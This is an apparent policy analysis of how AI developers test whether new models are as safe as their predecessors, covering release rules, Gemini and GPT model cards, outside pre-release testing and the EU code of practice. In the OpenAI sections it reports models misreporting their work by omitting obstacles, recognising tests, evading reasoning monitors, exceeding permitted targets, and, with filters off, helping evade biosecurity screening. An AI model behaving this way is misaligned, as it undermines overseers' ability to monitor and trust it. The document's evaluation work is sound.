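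Suppose a company starts with a harm rate of 2.0% and considers seven candidates in turn. The first is slightly less safe. The second benefits from a new training method that cuts the harm rate to 1.1%, and each later candidate is 0.3 points worse than the one before. The ordinary margin is half a percentage point, and the tests are so large that chance hardly matters. The company could use any of these rules:

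- **Previous model:** compare each candidate with the model in use.
- **Anchor model:** compare each candidate with the first model, which the company keeps unchanged.
- **Safest so far:** compare each candidate with the safest model approved to date.
- **Loss budget:** compare with the model in use, but stop accepting losses once they would total more than one point. Gains earn nothing back.
- **Shrinking margin:** compare with the model in use, and halve the margin after each release.

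The table shows the harm rate of the model in use after each decision:

| Candidate's harm rate | Previous model | Anchor model | Safest so far | Loss budget | Shrinking margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
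| 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

If the company compares each candidate with the previous model, it accepts every candidate and ends up with a worse model than it started with. The anchor rules out only the last candidate. It guarantees that the harm rate never exceeds 2.5%, but it lets the rate more than double after the second release. Baseline had the same weakness in the simulations.

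Comparing each candidate with the safest model so far preserves most of the improvement, because once the company has released a model with a harm rate of 1.1%, no model above 1.6% can pass. For a single harm rate, this is the same as BAC's requirement of non-inferiority to every approved model, since a candidate at most half a point worse than the safest model is also at most half a point worse than any other. With several kinds of harm, different models may be the safest on each, and the candidate has to be non-inferior to the safest model on each.

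Under this rule, hardly any useful model could pass if the safest model achieved its low harm rate by refusing too much. The company should make a model the new reference only if its rate of unjustified refusals is also acceptable. It should also require a superiority test, as BABR does for benchmarks, so that a lucky score doesn't change the reference.

The loss budget allows 0.9 points of losses and then rejects the candidate at 2.0%, which would bring total losses to 1.2 points. If gains restored the budget, the rule would be the same as an anchor with a one-point margin, because losses minus gains equal the difference from the first model.

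A real company doesn't know the true losses, so it has to decide what to count against the budget. Observed losses tend to understate the true ones. Counting the upper end of each confidence interval is more cautious, but even a model as safe as the reference would then use up some of the budget. The company could instead divide the budget in advance, giving each of the seven releases a margin of a seventh of a point. Each test would then need about 12 times as many prompts as with a half-point margin.

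The shrinking margin is stricter still. The margins of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on never add up to more than one point, however many models the company releases. But halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts required, so if the first test needs 4,200 prompts, the tenth needs about 1.1 billion.

Shrinking the error rate requires far fewer extra prompts than shrinking the margin. Sun and colleagues divide a total error allowance among an unlimited number of updates by making each update's share proportional to $1/k^2$, where $k$ is its place in the sequence. In an ordinary non-inferiority test with 90% power, cutting the error rate to a hundredth, from 2.5% to 0.025%, slightly more than doubles the number of prompts, while cutting the margin to a hundredth multiplies it by 10,000. A company can therefore strictly limit mistaken approvals over many releases with a moderate increase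 in prompts, but it needs a good reference model to control the losses it deliberately permits through the margin.

A release policy could also require every new model to be safer than its predecessor. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describes a rule of this kind for ordinary prediction models, which accepts an update only if it is confidently better by more than a set margin. On 11 datasets, 1.1% of the updates it accepted failed to improve results on new data, compared with 19.1% for a rule that accepted any apparent gain. For AI releases, requiring superior safety would prevent biocreep, but it would almost always block a more useful model that was exactly as safe as its predecessor.

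Of these rules, comparing each new model with the safest model so far seems best for most companies. It preserves improvements, and the test can stay the same size from one release to the next.

### Fixed comparators in medicine

Regulators already use an anchor for generic drugs. A company that wants to sell a generic compares it with the original product, not with another generic. In a typical study, volunteers take both products, and researchers measure how much of the active substance reaches the blood. For most drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Every generic has to meet the same limits against the original, so differences can't build up from one generic to the next. Two generics can still differ from each other by more than either differs from the original.

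China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, keeps the comparator fixed between registrations. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a manufacturer that retrains its software on new data must compare the result with the last registered version. If performance differs significantly, the manufacturer must submit the update for review. Otherwise it can manage the change itself. This prevents a series of small updates from each lowering the standard for the next. But a loss that goes undetected can still pass, and each new registration can reset the standard.

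*A victim of its own progress* proposes changing the margin instead of the comparator. It recommends basing margins for migraine drugs at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on its result in an earlier comparison with another drug. A comparator with a small proven effect would then get a narrow margin. An AI company could similarly compare a candidate with its predecessor but subtract any loss since the anchor from the margin. If the anchor has a harm rate of 2.0% and the predecessor 2.3%, a margin of 0.5 percentage points would shrink to 0.2. In principle this sets the same limit as comparing with the anchor directly, and it could help if the anchor is difficult to run.

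### Keeping an anchor usable

To use an old model as a reference, a company needs the model's weights, its original system prompt, safety filters, tools and software, and the hardware to run them. Kaplan found that even an unchanged model can score differently on another server, so the company should check from time to time that the reference model still gives similar results on a fixed set of prompts.

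If the company can no longer run the anchor, it can have the current judge grade the anchor's saved responses alongside the candidate's. This avoids problems caused by a change of judge, but it limits the comparison to old prompts, which may have leaked into the candidate's training data. Before retiring an anchor, the company could test it and its replacement on the same new prompts and record how much they differ.

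An old anchor may also become less safe as people learn to manipulate it. Suppose it gave harmful responses to 2% of prompts when it was new, but gives them to 10% of newer prompts that use more recent tricks. With a margin of half a percentage point, a new model could pass with a harm rate of almost 10.5% on the newer prompts. The company would do better to replace the anchor whenever a newer model proves safer on both older and newer prompts.

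For some harms, no earlier model can serve as the anchor. A model that could only write text has no rate of harmful browser actions to compare with that of a model that controls a web browser. Until the company has released a model with the same abilities, it would need another way to decide how much harm is acceptable.

A good anchor also doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that an AI agent's score on a time-limited test can rise with every update while its true score, without the time limit, falls. A longer time limit reveals the decline. An AI company could guard against this by giving the anchor and its current model a much more thorough test every few releases, with longer conversations and more determined attempts to provoke harm. Outside testers can repeat that comparison only if the company still gives them access to the anchor.

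## What developers publish about each model and its predecessor

Most outsiders can't run an old model against a new one, so they depend on the comparisons that companies publish in system cards, which Google calls model cards. Google's cards for its Gemini models come closest to the design of a non-inferiority test, because they report safety as a change from an earlier model.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash

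In April 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model that followed Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports automated tests of how often each model breaks Google's content rules, which cover harms such as hate speech, dangerous instructions and bad medical advice. The preview broke the rules 4.1 percentage points more often than 2.0 Flash on text prompts and 9.6 points more often on prompts with images. With the version on general release by June, the gaps grew to 8.7 and 12.9 points.

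Google said it trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely, and that they would answer some prompts earlier models had wrongly refused. The score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. Under the strict two-condition rule, this gain cannot offset the 12.9-point loss on images, which is more than 25 times a half-point margin.

Google compared both the preview and the general release with 2.0 Flash, so the two can also be compared with each other. If Google scored them on the same version of the test, the general release was 4.6 points worse than the preview on text and 3.3 points worse on images. A card that compared the general release only with the preview would have shown these smaller losses instead of the losses relative to 2.0 Flash, and would have left out more than half of the total loss on images.

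Google also had evaluators outside the development team run a second set of tests, called assurance evaluations. The evaluators withheld the prompts from the developers so that nobody could train the model to pass. Google reported "similar safety performance" to 2.0 Flash on these tests but published no figures, so readers can't tell whether the two sets of tests gave different results because of the prompts, the scoring or a loose definition of "similar".

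### The Flash releases since then

Google has kept the same format for later models. The next table combines five Google DeepMind model cards: *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). All figures are changes in percentage points, and lower is better in every column.

| Release | Compared with | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Unjustified refusals |
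|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Most of the safety changes are improvements or close to zero, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. The largest loss is from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash, when multilingual violations rose by 5.4 points. Google wrote that safety in other languages had "regressed slightly". Two months earlier, it had reported a fall of almost the same size, 5.45 points, and written that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor. A margin fixed in advance would have prevented this inconsistency, because a change of that size would have had to count as large or small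 in both directions.

The multilingual figure is also an average over several languages. If the test covered ten languages equally, a rise of 5.4 points could mean a rise of 5.4 points in each language, or 27 points in two languages and no change in the other eight.

Unjustified refusals rose in all four 2026 releases, although Google described them as low each time. These refusals make a model less useful, not less safe, but the increases can add up as in biocreep because no model card compares the latest model with the one from before the increases began.

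The four zeros in a row in the image column are also odd, because the change would rarely be exactly zero if the test still separated the models. If two equally safe models got different results on 20 prompts, the chance of an even split would be about 18%, and the chance of four even splits in a row would be about one in a thousand. More probably, both models now get the same result on almost every image prompt, either because they have become very safe with images or because the prompts have become too easy. The zeros are weak evidence of equal safety until Google shows that the test can still detect a worse model.

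### Why the changes cannot be added up

Adding up each column does not reliably show how far Gemini has moved since 2.0 Flash, because Google revises its prompts and automated scoring between cards. Google warns in each card that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Starting with the general release of 2.5 Flash, the totals for 3.8 Flash would be 1.1 points worse on text, 1.5 points better in other languages and 10.6 points worse on images.

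Adding the changes reported between successive models can give the wrong total if the test changes. For example, suppose model A breaks the rules on 10% of prompts in an old test and model B on 6%, a fall of 4 points. The company then adds harder prompts. On the new test, B breaks the rules on 12% and model C on 16%, a rise of 4 points. The two changes add up to zero, so C seems as safe as A. But if A would have broken the rules on 20% of prompts in the new test, C is 4 points safer. The sum is correct only if the difference between A and B is the same on both tests.

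Google could settle the matter by running an older model on the current test and publishing the difference. It released the four Flash models of 2026 within about 15 weeks, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of all its cards. Running 3 Flash once on the September test would have shown directly how 3.8 Flash compared with the model in use at the start of the year.

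Google also does not publish the violation rates themselves. If 3.7 Flash broke the rules on 2% of the multilingual prompts, a rise of 5.4 points multiplied the rate by 3.7. If it broke them on 20%, the rate rose by 27%, which is within a ratio margin of 1.3.

The published changes imply a minimum for some violation rates. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), text violations fell by 10.4 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, so 2.5 Pro must have broken the rules on at least 10.4% of the prompts. Rates that high suggest that the prompts are provocative, the scoring is strict, or both, so a rise of 5.4 points on the test does not mean 54,000 more violations per million ordinary conversations.

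### How the cards compare with a non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test needs a named reference, a margin fixed in advance, a confidence interval and a consequence for failing. Google's model cards fully provide only the reference, and they sometimes do so inconsistently. The results heading in the 3.8 Flash card names 3.7 Flash as the comparator, but a footnote about tone names 3 Flash, probably because it was left over from an older card.

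Google publishes no margin for the content rules. If it had used half a percentage point and judged only the observed changes, ignoring chance, Gemini 3, 3.5 and 3.6 Flash would have passed on all three kinds of violation. 3.7 Flash would have failed on text, and 3.8 Flash on other languages. Gemini 3 Pro would also have failed, because its image violations rose by 3.1 points, despite its large improvement on text. Google may well use a wider margin internally, and a wider one could be reasonable for provocative prompts, but readers can't judge that without knowing the margin.

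The cards also don't give intervals or the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate the intervals themselves. The next table shows how much this matters, assuming that the two models differ on 10% of prompts and that the margin is half a point.

| Published change | 95% interval with 1,000 prompts | Reading | 95% interval with 10,000 prompts | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Flash, text: +1.17 | −0.8 to 3.1 | Inconclusive | 0.6 to 1.8 | Worse by more than the margin |
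| 3.8 Flash, text: −0.4 | −2.4 to 1.6 | Inconclusive | −1.0 to 0.2 | Non-inferior |
| 3.8 Flash, multilingual: +5.4 | 3.5 to 7.3 | Worse by more than the margin | 4.8 to 6.0 | Worse by more than the margin |

On these assumptions, the rise in multilingual violations is far too large to be due to chance. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the two text results, including the apparent improvement, would not show whether the new model is better or worse than its predecessor.

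Google has also drawn conclusions from much smaller differences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the model "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on both safety and tone. Image violations fell by 0.33 points, but text violations rose by 0.10 and multilingual violations by 0.11. If the models differed on 2% of prompts, a 0.33-point change would need at least about 7,000 prompts to be significant, and a 0.10-point change about 77,000. It would have been fairer to describe the two models as about the same.

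Google marks losses in color but doesn't state what happens when a model gets worse. It released 3.8 Flash despite the rise of 5.4 points. Google may have a rule that counts this as a pass, but the card doesn't include it. One more line per test could give the margin, the number of prompts, both models' violation rates, and the number of prompts that produced a violation from only one of the models.

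### Google's manual review

Google defends releasing models with worse scores by saying that it expects the automated results to vary, so its staff read the responses that the automated judge flags and look for egregious or dangerous material. In the card for 3.8 Flash, as in the earlier ones, it reports that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". For 2.5 Flash, it added that the losses that weren't false positives mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, usually for creative work such as historical fiction.

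This information is useful because automated judges make many mistakes and a tasteless story does less damage than instructions for a weapon. But false positives explain a difference between the models only if the judge makes more of them on the new model. Suppose the judge flags 100 of the old model's responses to 1,000 prompts and 154 of the new model's, a rise of 5.4 percentage points. If half of the flags are wrong for each model and the judge misses nothing, the true rates are 5.0% and 7.7%, so the new model is still 2.7 points worse.

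The reviewers therefore have to check both models' flagged responses. If they removed the false positives only for the new model, they would compare its 77 real violations with the older model's 100 flags and conclude that the new model was safer. Google doesn't report whether its reviewers also checked the older model's flagged responses, or whether they knew which model wrote each one.

The claim that losses were not egregious changes what the test measures. If Google is mainly concerned about egregious violations, it could count them separately for each model and set a margin for that count, provided it defined "egregious" before seeing the results. The word "overwhelmingly" also implies that some losses were both genuine and egregious, but Google doesn't publish how many.

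### Several standards in one card

Comparison with the previous model is only one of the standards that Google applies. The card for 3.8 Flash uses several:

| What Google assessed | Standard | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Required launch thresholds | Met |
| Content rules, automated tests | 3.7 Flash | Similar overall, worse in other languages |
| Content rules, testing by specialists | 3.7 Flash | Similar or improved |
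| Problems outside the content rules | 3.1 Pro | No egregious concerns |
| Severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Set levels of capability, judged from the results for 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach any |

Child safety is the clearest example of a fixed requirement. Expert teams developed the thresholds, and the word "required" implies that a model that missed them would not launch. Google doesn't publish the thresholds or the scores, but the design makes sense because the company is unwilling to accept more harm to children in exchange for any gain in usefulness, so it holds every model to the same standard.

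Google's framework for severe risks defines critical capability levels, at which a model could seriously increase the danger of a catastrophe unless Google adds protections. Each level has a lower alert threshold. Google ran a full assessment of 3.7 Flash and concluded that the model had reached no critical level. Google then relied on that result for 3.8 Flash, because its assessments had found no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas the framework covers.

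This also compares a model with its predecessor, but on capability instead of behaviour. Google claims that the new model is not materially more capable than one it has already cleared. Like a non-inferiority claim, this needs a margin, here a definition of "material", but the card doesn't give one.

Google explained its reasoning for such shortcuts in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google leaves a "safety buffer" below each critical level. If a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before its next regular round of testing won't reach the critical level. But 3.7 Flash had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, some experts obtained accurate, usable information covering every stage of both scenarios that Google tested. Google judged the model to be below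 the critical level because its average results were modest and it needed expert guidance on some details.

The buffer argument therefore doesn't cover 3.8 Flash in those two areas, so the case for the model depends entirely on the finding of no material increase. Google reported additional cyber testing for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash because earlier models had reached the alert threshold. It reports no additional testing in the card for 3.8 Flash, although the assessments it mentions may have included some.

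The shortcut has also become harder to defend. In 2025 Google relied on its assessments of larger models for 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, which it described as less capable than those models. If the stronger model is below a dangerous level, the weaker one probably is too. In July 2026 Google used Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same way for 3.6 Flash, calling 3.1 Pro the most generally capable model at the time. Yet 3.6 Flash scored higher in all ten benchmark results the card gives for both models. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. Machine learning research is one of the areas Google's framework covers. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure the ability to cause a catastrophe, so Google's conclusion may still be right, but it needed more support than a general statement about capability.

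Google gave 3.7 Flash its own assessment the following month, and also assessed its next generation separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It also covers tests by outside experts and the possibility that the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms.

### OpenAI's comparisons

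OpenAI also compares its models with their predecessors, but gives some results as numbers and others in words. It released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, on 17 November 2026, along with a smaller model called Sol. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists the main findings of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), most of which compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra from September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds some detail on how the models behave at work.

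| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | Finding for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| About level | Most tests of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), especially those in which it carries out tasks on its own |
| Better | Fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks |
| Worse | More likely to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when it reports on its work |
| Worse | More signs that it recognises tests |
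| Worse | In some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning |
| Worse, then adjusted | Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules |

OpenAI reports the losses and describes its response to some of them. After finding weaker resistance to jailbreaks, it changed which high-risk requests the models refuse, a change that Mowshowitz considers a partial repair. It also added instructions to Codex, its coding product, that substantially reduce the omissions. But the headline findings have no margins or intervals, so "similar" could mean that the difference was measured well and is near zero, or that the test was too noisy to detect one.

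If GPT-6.2 Astra recognises more tests and behaves better when it does, an alignment score equal to GPT-6 Astra's could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the demands on models to rise, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores can't confirm that forecast. He also thought GPT-6 Astra was badly aligned to begin with, which would make matching it a low standard. That concern applies to any comparison with a predecessor.

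Monitoring has become harder in two consecutive releases. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI had already reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of that evidence came from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it may overstate the problem in normal use. Each report compares a model only with its predecessor, so readers have to combine the two reports to see the trend.

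In the same overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning an improvement on one measure without a loss on another. GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. This is close to what the two-condition rule requires, but only for the two measures OpenAI chose to pair. If monitoring were included as a third safety measure, the comparison would also show a substantial loss.

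OpenAI's clearest numerical comparison comes from a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is permitted to act on. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. With any reasonable number of attempts, a drop that large can't be chance. It's much less certain that the true rate is zero. After no failures in 100 attempts, a 95% confidence interval still extends to 3.6%, and after none in 1,000, to about 0.4%.

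OpenAI added a similar caution six days after it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It wrote that an "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and asked readers to also consider the model's remaining failures, its awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

### Published comparisons and internal release rules

A company may apply much stricter rules than it publishes. According to the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google had at least a formal process, in which an internal council reviewed the assurance evaluations and "made release decisions". The council saw figures that the public didn't, and it may have used a non-inferiority margin. The card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions ethics and safety reviews before release, but it doesn't mention a council or prompts withheld from the developers. Google may have changed its process, or only how it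 describes it.

Developers may also publish results long after testing, or not at all. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke the company's public commitments. When a card appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that its lateness and missing results suggested Google hadn't finished testing before the launch. Outsiders couldn't confirm this or the more innocent explanation he also offered, that Google had finished the tests but decided to withhold the results until the model was available to everyone.

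In one outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a comparison with a predecessor led to a change before release. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological misuse, gained access to the model on 26 October 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI normally trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate filters to block them. SecureBio tested a version with the biological filters switched off and asked it for help evading biosecurity screening. The model rarely refused, although earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests under the same conditions.

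SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. With the filters off, the corrected model refused every request on the task. Versions with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected even without the correction. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed the loss of refusals in the underlying model.

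No formal margin was needed to detect a loss this large, since a model that almost never refuses is plainly different from one that refuses. The retest used the same task that had revealed the problem, so the perfect score doesn't show how the model handles other dangerous requests. But unlike readers of model cards, SecureBio had access to the new model before its release, earlier results to compare it with, and a developer that changed the model in response.

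## Comparison with a predecessor or a fixed limit

SecureBio found that a model rarely refused to help people evade biosecurity screening, which would be worrying even without an earlier model for comparison. Most safety results are less clear, and whether a model passes can depend on what the company compares it with. A relative gate is a release rule that passes a candidate if it is non-inferior in safety to a reference model. A fixed limit passes a candidate if its harm rate or risk is below a set level, regardless of how earlier models performed.

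### The case for each rule

A relative gate can work even with a badly calibrated test. Suppose an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses from every model. A candidate with a true harm rate of 2% then has a measured rate of about 3%, so it fails a fixed limit of 2.5% even though its true rate is below the limit. In a comparison with an equally safe reference model, these false alarms cancel out. Missed harm makes a relative gate too lenient, but the error is usually smaller than with a fixed limit. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, a true rate of 4% is measured as 2%, while a true difference of half a percentage point is measured as a quarter of a point.

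A relative gate also lets people avoid arguing about what harm rate is acceptable. Doctors, engineers and regulators who disagree about whether 2% is acceptable may still agree that the next model shouldn't be much worse than the current one. But they are then treating the current model's release as evidence that its harm rate is acceptable. This is reasonable if many people have used the model for a year and the company has looked for any resulting harm, but much less so if the company released it in a hurry and never checked.

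A fixed limit doesn't require trust in past decisions about earlier models, because a series of small losses can't move it and a bad predecessor doesn't loosen it. It also works when there is no predecessor to compare against, as with a company's first model or a model with a new ability.

Testing against a fixed limit can also require fewer responses, because only one model has to answer the prompts. If the true harm rate is 2%, a company needs about 8,200 responses for a 90% chance of showing that the rate is below 2.5%. The paired comparison with a half-point margin needed 16,800. A company needs far fewer responses from a very safe model. If the model gives no harmful responses to 370 prompts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its harm rate is just below 1%.

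A fixed limit requires someone to choose a number, which can be uncomfortable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites as one possible limit a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would add up to about 65%. A relative gate could permit the same risk without requiring anyone to state it.

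The main weakness of a fixed limit is that it works only if scores stay comparable over time. If testers add harder prompts, an unchanged model's harm rate might rise from 2% to 5%, and the model would then fail a limit of 2.5%. If old prompts leak into training data, the limit becomes easier to meet. Scores are even harder to compare between companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that developers' evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Two companies' models could therefore meet the same nominal limit but differ greatly in risk.

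A company can check for changes in its test's difficulty by running an old model on every new version. If the old model's score rises from 2% to 5%, the company knows that the prompts became harder and can adjust the limit. METR also ties a limit to older models. In its template, METR describes a dangerous level of help with biological weapons and presumes that a model has reached it if the model performs about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. As a precaution, the developers of those models had treated them as possibly that dangerous.

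### When the two rules disagree

Suppose a company has a fixed limit of 2% and a non-inferiority margin of half a percentage point. In one case, an unsafe model has an equally unsafe successor. In the other, a very safe model has a slightly worse successor. Both models in each pair answer the same 10,000 prompts, and they disagree on 4% of them in the first case and 0.9% in the second.

| | Unsafe predecessor | Very safe predecessor |
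|---|---|---|
| Reference model's harm rate | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Candidate's harm rate | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| 95% interval for the difference (points) | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| **Relative gate** | Pass | Fail |
| 95% interval for the candidate's own rate | 5.5% to 6.5% | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| **Fixed limit** | Fail | Pass |

When the predecessor is unsafe, the fixed limit can block a new model that is no more dangerous than the one people already use. Blocking it doesn't protect anyone by itself, because the old model stays in service with the same harm rate. Users also miss any improvements in the new model. The limit helps only if the company also applies it to the old model and has to repair or withdraw that model. Comparison with the predecessor correctly shows that switching would do no extra harm, but not whether either model should be on sale.

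The candidate's harmful response rate of 0.9% is well below the 2% limit, but it is more than four times the very safe predecessor's 0.2%, a difference of 7,000 harmful responses per million prompts of this kind. If the company chose 2% as the rate at which it would stop selling a model, then a model at 0.9% is tolerable but still a poor replacement for one at 0.2%. The relative gate would be too strict only if every harm rate below 2% were negligible, which few companies could claim for serious harms.

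### More users and more capable models

Both rules miss part of the danger if they look only at the harm rate. The expected harm in a month is roughly

$$H = N \times p \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $p$ is the share with a harmful response and $s$ is the average damage that each one does.

Suppose the reference model has 500 million conversations a month and gives harmful responses in 20 of every million, or 10,000 in total. A candidate with the same rate passes both a relative gate and a fixed limit of 25 per million. But if people use the candidate twice as much because it is more useful, the number of harmful responses doubles to 20,000. If its greater ability also makes each one 1.5 times as damaging, the total damage triples. To keep total damage from rising, the company would have to cut the rate to about 6.7 per million.

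Graders can easily miss the increase in damage because they usually label each response as harmful or harmless. A vague description of a cyberattack and a working program that carries it out may each count as one harmful response. A company that expects a new model to be much more capable should therefore grade severity too, or set a separate margin for the worst responses.

Growth in use can reduce total harm, for example if the new users come from a rival product with twice the harm rate. If the main victims are the users themselves, growth leaves each user's risk per conversation unchanged. But the risk to other people, such as patients in a hospital that suffers a cyberattack, grows with total use. For these harms, the company could limit the total number of harmful responses, which would lower the permitted rate as use grows.

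### Approval by order of arrival

Statisticians in the drug industry objected that relative rules make approval depend on which product arrives first. Huitfeldt and Hummel (2011), in *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials*, presented comments from the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry on the FDA's M2 requirement, under which a new drug must preserve part of an established drug's effect. They warned that a new drug could outperform a placebo and have a better observed result than the approved drug, yet still be impossible to approve.

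Suppose the first drug beat a placebo by 4 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 6. M1 is 2 points, and M2 is 1 point if a new drug must keep half the effect. In a trial against the first drug, a second drug does half a point better, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 2.5 points better. The second drug fails because the trial hasn't excluded a loss of 1 point. Yet the two trials together suggest that it beats a placebo by 4.5 points, with an interval of about 1.7 to 7.3. If the second drug had arrived first, the company could have tested it against a placebo and would probably have won approval.

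Huitfeldt and Hummel also thought that the FDA worried too much about approving bad drugs and too little about losing good ones.

The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose the model in use has a harm rate of 2.2%, the margin is half a percentage point, and the company has two candidates with rates of 1.8% and 1.0%. If the 1.8% model is ready first, the company can release it and later replace it with the other. If the 1.0% model is released first, it becomes the reference, and the 1.8% model fails because its rate is more than half a point higher. A fixed limit of 2% would pass both models in either order.

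When one model replaces another, this is mostly a good result. The company is deciding whether to move its users to the new model, and that decision should depend on which model they have now. Drugs are different because a new one usually joins the old one on the market, and doctors can choose between them.

The objection is stronger when each company's models are compared only with its own earlier ones. A careful company whose model has a harm rate of 0.2% could not release one with a rate of 0.8%, while a rival whose model has a rate of 3% could release one at 3.4%. The careful company would also have a reason not to release an unusually safe model, because that would raise the standard for its later models. A fixed limit for every company would stop the rival, but a careful company that also kept comparing new models with its own earlier ones would still hold itself to a stricter standard.

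### Who chooses the comparator

A company can also gain by choosing a weak comparator, because the least safe of its earlier models is the easiest to match. Naming the reference in advance, for example as the safest model approved so far, removes most of this choice. But the company could still test the old model without a safety filter used in deployment, or argue that the safest model was a different kind of product and doesn't count. Someone outside the company should be able to reject both the choice of reference and its setup. A fixed limit avoids the choice of comparator but gives the company a similar reason to choose easy prompts or a lenient judge.

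### The EU's rule for similarly safe models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a relative gate. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The gate is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Commission says is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of a model.

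Before releasing a model, a company normally does a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable and adds safeguards if they aren't. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers act as fixed limits, although the company sets them itself and may go past one if it adds enough protection.

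If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", the company can skip some of this work. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. An earlier model can be a safe reference if it meets these requirements:

- It has completed a full assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, has its report. A model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 doesn't need any of this.
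- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. To use another developer's model, the company needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

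- **Scenarios:** The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- **Benchmarks:** On light-weight tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
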